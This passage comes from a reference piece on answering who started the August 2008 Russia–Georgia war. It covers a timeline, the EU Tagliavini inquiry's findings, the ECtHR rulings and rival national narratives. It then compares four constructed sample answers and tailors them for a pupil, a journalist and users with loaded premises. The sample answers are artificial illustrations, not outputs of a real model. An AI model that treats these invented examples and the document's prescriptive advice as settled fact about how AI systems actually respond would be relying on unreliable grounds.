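| 1–7 August | Georgian and South Ossetian forces exchanged fire, and South Ossetia evacuated civilians to Russia. | Who provoked the fighting |
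| 7 August, 19:00 | Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, announced a ceasefire. | Who broke it about three hours later |
| 7 August, 23:35–23:50 | Saakashvili ordered an attack, and Georgian artillery opened fire on Tskhinvali, South Ossetia's main town. | Whether a Russian invasion had already begun |
| 8 August | Georgian troops entered Tskhinvali, and Russia joined the war. | When Russian troops arrived, and whether Georgians deliberately attacked Russian peacekeepers |
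| 10–12 August | Georgia withdrew, Russian troops advanced into other parts of Georgia, and both governments accepted a ceasefire. | Whether Russia was still acting in defence |

The time of Russia's entry matters most for deciding who started the war. Georgia told the inquiry that Russian troops had begun to deploy on a large scale early on 7 August. Russia said its first units crossed the border at 14:30 on 8 August. If Georgia was right, it fired its artillery in response to an invasion.

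Tagliavini's team could not substantiate a large Russian incursion before 8 August. But it also doubted Russia's version, because some Russian forces other than peacekeepers seemed to have been in South Ossetia before 14:30 that day, and Russian air strikes seemed to have started that morning. The investigators had no access to intelligence reports or intelligence satellite imagery, which might have settled the matter.

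Georgia's explanation also changed. As the operation began, the Georgian general Mamuka Kurashvili said its aim was to restore "constitutional order" in South Ossetia. The government later called his statement unauthorised and said Georgia had been countering an invasion. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) rejected former American vice president Dick Cheney's claim that Russian commanders had led South Ossetian attacks on Georgian villages that August. It said that fire had been exchanged between Georgian and Ossetian villages, but that Russian peacekeepers took no part until the Georgian offensive.

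### Two dates and four first events

Georgians still argue about whether the war began on 7 or 8 August. *The anatomy of real sabotage* (Maglakelidze, 2026) reports that Georgia's government has blamed the war on Saakashvili's government, not Russia, for the third year running. Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze said Russian troops entered on 8 August, after "Saakashvili's regime bombed Tskhinvali" the day before. Some opposition parties call the 8 August date a Russian narrative and say the war began on 7 August, when the first Russian forces entered.

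Russians use the later date too. The newspaper Kommersant titled a photo history of the war *Война 08.08.08* ("War 08.08.08", 2023), but its summary begins with Georgian troops entering Tskhinvali.

| Date | First event | Who begins there |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Russian troops enter South Ossetia | Georgia's government in 2009, some opposition parties now |
| Night of 7–8 August | Georgian artillery shells Tskhinvali | The EU inquiry, for the large-scale fighting |
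| 8 August | Georgian troops enter Tskhinvali | Kommersant |
| 8 August | Russian troops enter South Ossetia | Georgia's prime minister in 2026 |

A model that gives only a date therefore hasn't told the user who acted first. Kobakhidze's version also shows that identifying the first event doesn't necessarily settle blame, since he says the war began with Russia's entry but blames a Georgian.

Shalva Papuashvili, the speaker of Georgia's parliament, tried to set the dates aside. According to Geotimes' *შალვა პაპუაშვილი* (2026), he said the real question was why the war began, and that there would have been no war if a patriotic party like his own had been in power. He was comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different Georgian government. The same comparison applies to Russia, since a different government in Moscow might also have avoided war.

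### What the inquiry decided

The EU's Council of Ministers set up the inquiry in December 2008 to investigate "the origins and the course of the conflict", and asked it to cover a period long enough to include all the conflict's possible causes. Tagliavini's team sent questions to the authorities in Georgia, Russia, South Ossetia and Abkhazia. The team said that its task was to establish facts and that it was not a tribunal.

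The team used a flexible starting point rather than a single one, and gave more detail the closer events came to 7 August. A model could do the same in a short answer by covering the early 1990s in a clause and the night of the attack in a full sentence.

The IIFFMCG concluded that the large-scale conflict began with the shelling of Tskhinvali, but treated the shelling as the climax of a long build-up of tension and provocation. The shelling was unlawful even if Georgia was responding to attacks on its villages, because firing rockets and heavy artillery into a town for much of the night was neither necessary nor proportionate.

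If Georgian forces attacked Russian peacekeepers, Russia had a right to defend them. But much of what Russia did next, including its advance on Georgian towns, went far beyond reasonable defence. Georgia was acting in lawful self-defence when it resisted that advance. The two countries' legal positions reversed within a few days, so an account presents Georgia as the lawbreaker if it stops on the morning of 8 August and as the victim if it starts on 10 August.

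The investigators found no basis for Russia's accusation that Georgia had committed genocide, but found signs that South Ossetian forces or irregular groups had carried out ethnic cleansing of Georgians. They concluded that there was "no way to assign overall responsibility for the conflict to one side alone".

### How each side used the findings

Both governments welcomed the parts of the report they liked, which EurasiaNet's *EU report pins blame on both Georgia and Russia for 2008 war* (2009) called "selective satisfaction". Russian officials stressed that Georgia had opened the fighting, while Georgian officials stressed Russia's provocations beforehand and its invasion afterward. In *On main findings of the Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2009), the Georgian representative Gaprindashvili told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE)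 that Georgia agreed with the main findings but disputed some assessments.

Abkhaz World's partisan article *Peace at Seven Grad by Midnight August* shortens the findings further, citing the inquiry as part of its proof that "Georgia began the war, then rewrote its story". The first half of that claim fairly summarizes one finding, but a reader would not guess that the same investigators condemned much of Russia's campaign.

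Geotimes' *ირაკლი კობახიძე* (2026) reports that Kobakhidze cited a Council of Europe resolution as saying that the conflict became a full-scale war after Saakashvili's regime bombed Tskhinvali. He acknowledged that the resolution's wording is "the Georgian side", not "Saakashvili's regime", and said that he quotes it differently.

In its 2009 statement to the inquiry, Russia made the same distinction, blaming "Mr. Saakashvili's criminal regime" and not the Georgian people. South Ossetia's authorities reject that distinction and insist that Georgia as a state must share the responsibility, according to The Messenger's *Tskhinvali De Facto Regime Rejects Tbilisi's Position on 2008 War* (2026). Kobakhidze's account still differs from Russia's, because he also condemns the Russian occupation of Georgian territory.

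In its *Judgment in the case concerning the armed conflict between Georgia and the Russian Federation* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that events during the active fighting, from 8 to 12 August, fell outside Russia's jurisdiction under the human rights convention. It held by sixteen votes to one that events after the ceasefire fell within it. Jurisdiction determines whether a state must answer to the court for what happened in a place, which is a separate question from who started the fighting.

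Both governments still claimed victory. Caucasian Knot's *ECtHR partially grants Georgia's claim against Russian troops' actions in South Ossetia* (2021) reports that Russia was pleased that the court had not recognised the war as a Russian invasion, and that Georgia treated the ruling as a basis for recovering its lost regions. The court later ordered Russia to pay Georgia more than 129 million euros, according to InterPressNews' *Strasbourg Court holds that Russia is to pay more than 129 million euros*. A model would be wrong to cite either ruling as proof of who began the war.

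Deliberate spin may explain only part of the disagreement. In *Spinning the past*, Wertsch and Karumidze (2009) argue that each nation also interprets new events through a "narrative template", a basic plot its people know from older stories about their past. They trace the radically different Russian and Georgian views of the 2008 war to two such templates.

The statements to the inquiry fit this idea fairly well. Russia described a "treacherous attack" on peaceful people that left it no choice but to fight. Georgia described an invasion by Russia, which Georgian histories mainly treat as a threat to the nation's existence, according to the inquiry's experts. A model that learned from such histories might reproduce the plot even if it changed the starting date. But Georgia's present leaders tell a story with a Georgian traitor in it, so a national template doesn't determine what every politician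 will say.

### Four answers to one question

The four answers below are examples written for this reference, not the output of a real model. Each is about 100 words long and answers the question "Who started the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008?"

**Withholding a verdict**

> Russia and Georgia fought a five-day war in August 2008 over South Ossetia, a region that had broken away from Georgia in the early 1990s. After weeks of clashes, heavy fighting broke out around the town of Tskhinvali on the night of 7 August. Russian troops entered South Ossetia, and some advanced well into the rest of Georgia. France's president helped arrange a ceasefire on 12 August. About 850 people died, and more than 100,000 fled their homes. People still disagree about who was to blame, and this answer takes no side.

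**Giving both accounts**

Georgia's government told an EU inquiry that Russia began the war by invading on 7 August 2008, while Russia said Georgia began it by attacking South Ossetia that night. Georgia said it had put up with separatist attacks on its villages and opened fire in self-defence. Russia said it stepped in to protect civilians and its own peacekeepers. South Ossetia's leaders started their account in the late 1980s, when Georgian nationalists wanted "Georgia for Georgians". The present Georgian government blames former president Mikheil Saakashvili for starting the war. Opposition politicians say that blaming him harms Georgia.

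**Stating what the evidence supports**

> Georgia began the large-scale fighting late on 7 August 2008 by shelling Tskhinvali, South Ossetia's main town. There had been months of provocations on several sides, and clashes had been worsening since June. Russia had reportedly armed and trained the separatists, and its response to the shelling went far beyond defending its peacekeepers. An EU inquiry judged both the shelling and much of Russia's advance unlawful, and held that no one side was responsible for the whole conflict. It could not confirm Georgia's claim that a large Russian invasion had begun before the shelling, though some extra Russian troops seem to have arrived before Russia said they did.

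**Naming the window and the question**

> If you're asking who turned months of clashes into open war, it was Georgia, which shelled Tskhinvali in South Ossetia late on 7 August 2008. This answer covers 1 to 12 August. Georgian and South Ossetian forces had exchanged fire for days before the attack, and Russia responded by sending its army deep into Georgia. An account starting in spring would add Russia's military build-up in Abkhazia and NATO's promise of membership to Georgia, which help explain why the crisis came that year. An account starting in 1991 would add the war that split South Ossetia from Georgia and left the two in dispute.

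### How the answers compare

Nobody has tested these answers on readers, so the row on blame is a prediction.

| | No verdict | Both accounts | Evidence | Window and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | True, but omits who shelled Tskhinvali | Reports the claims correctly without checking them | Follows the inquiry, including its doubts | True, but omits the doubts about when Russian troops arrived |
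| Likely view of blame | Mostly Russia | Whichever side the reader already trusted | Georgia for the opening, Russia for what followed | Mostly Georgia |
| Georgia's fair objection | Omits Russia's support for the separatists | Omits Russia's advance into the rest of Georgia | Puts Georgia's act before Russia's preparations | "Responded" makes the invasion sound like mere defence |
| Russia's fair objection | Hides the Georgian attack | Treats an unconfirmed invasion like an undisputed attack | Does not say that peacekeepers reportedly died | Omits the peacekeepers altogether |
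| First sentence alone | Names the war but not who started it | Shows that there are two stories | Gives both main findings | Answers one version of the question |

The answer without a verdict is one of the least neutral. The only troops it mentions are Russian, because "heavy fighting broke out" leaves out the Georgian gunners. The inquiry's own introduction uses a similar phrase, but the investigators went on to name the attacker. Adding "when Georgian artillery began shelling the town" would fix the omission without assigning moral blame. Because some readers would still take those words as a verdict, the answer should also mention the earlier clashes, but it should not leave out the shelling.

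The dual-narrative answer tells a user what each government believed, or at least claimed, so it is most useful to someone trying to understand why Russians and Georgians misunderstand each other. But its first sentence treats two claims as equal even though one has much stronger support. A model could add "The inquiry could not confirm the invasion" and cut the reference to "Georgia for Georgians". The last sentence is worth keeping because, without it, a model that learned Georgia's account from texts of 2008 would attribute that account to a government that has since abandoned much of it.

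The evidence answer is the best of the four for a user who asks the plain question. Its opening sentence is long, at 33 words, but someone who reads only that sentence learns who began the large-scale fighting, that provocations came first and that Russia's response was excessive. Georgians can still object that an attack ordered under pressure from a far stronger neighbour deserves more context, but the answer includes enough facts for readers to debate how much weight to give that pressure.

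The answer that states its time window explains more of the background, but a hurried user may remember "Georgia did" from its first sentence and forget the condition before it. Moving Russia's advance into that sentence would help. The condition is worth keeping because it lets someone who wants to know why the region was in dispute see that they need a different answer.

None of the four answers mentions the ethnic cleansing of Georgians in South Ossetia. It happened during and after the fighting, so it can't explain how the war began, but an answer to "Who was to blame for the war?" would be badly incomplete without it.

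### A pupil, a journalist and a user with a culprit in mind

A pupil of 13 or 14 may not know what South Ossetia is, and needs short sentences more than a list of legal findings. The evidence answer could become:

South Ossetia is a small region that broke away from Georgia in the 1990s with some help from Russia. In the summer of 2008, its fighters and Georgian forces kept shooting at each other. On the night of 7 August, Georgia's army shelled the region's main town, and the clashes became a war. Russia's army drove the Georgians back and then pushed deep into Georgia. Investigators concluded that Georgia and Russia had both broken international law.

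The model could then turn the two accounts into an exercise with sources by offering the opening lines of the two governments' statements and asking which claims the pupil could check. The pupil would already have a chronology to check them against. If a Georgian pupil needs a date for an exam, the model should explain why people give two dates and suggest asking the teacher which event the question means.

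A journalist on deadline needs a sentence to print, with a source. The safest one puts both findings together:

> An EU-commissioned inquiry found in 2009 that the war began with an unlawful Georgian attack on Tskhinvali and that much of Russia's military response was also unlawful.

Two separate sentences would be easier to read, but an editor short of space might cut the second. *EU Report Targets Both Sides in Georgia-Russia Conflict* (Iliopoulos, 2009) first reports that the inquiry found that Georgia started the conflict, and then that the attack followed a long period of tension. Anyone who quotes only the first part will misrepresent the findings.

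The model should also tell the journalist which claims have changed. Russian officials first said that about 2,000 civilians had died in South Ossetia, then reduced the figure to 162. The New York Times did not report until November 2008 that independent observers' accounts had cast doubt on Georgia's claim to have acted defensively, according to a passage quoted in *How to Screw Up a War Story*, a hostile commentary in The Exiled. When a reporter is covering a war in its first week, there is no inquiry to cite, so the model should attribute every claim about who fired first and say what nobody has confirmed yet.

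Finally, suppose one user asks "Why did Russia start the war in 2008?" and another asks "Why did Georgia start the war in 2008?" The facts should be the same in both replies, but the corrections should differ, because the evidence supports one premise better than the other. The first user might read:

> Georgia began the large-scale fighting by shelling Tskhinvali late on 7 August, after months of clashes. Russia said it intervened to protect its peacekeepers and citizens, but its army went much further than that required. Russia also opposed Georgia's plan to join NATO and wanted to keep its influence in the region.

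The second might read:

> Georgia began the large-scale fighting by shelling Tskhinvali late on 7 August, but there had already been months of clashes. Its government said it was stopping a Russian invasion, a claim an EU inquiry could not confirm. President Saakashvili had long wanted to regain South Ossetia, which Russia was supporting. Russia's army then did much more than was needed to protect its peacekeepers.

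A grader comparing the two replies might see bias, since only the first contradicts the user outright. Softening that correction would make the replies look more balanced but leave the first user misinformed. The motives also have scholarly support. The political geographer Gerard Toal, writing as Ó Tuathail (2008), lists the legacy of past violence, Saakashvili's aggressive style of leadership and Russia's renewed great-power ambitions among the main causes.

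A third user might ask "Why did Saakashvili start the war?", which matches the current Georgian government's account. The model can confirm that Saakashvili ordered the attack, because Georgia's own statement to the inquiry gives the time of the order. It should add that Russian decisions also shaped the war, and that Georgians and South Ossetians disagree about whether the Georgian state shares responsibility for its president's order.
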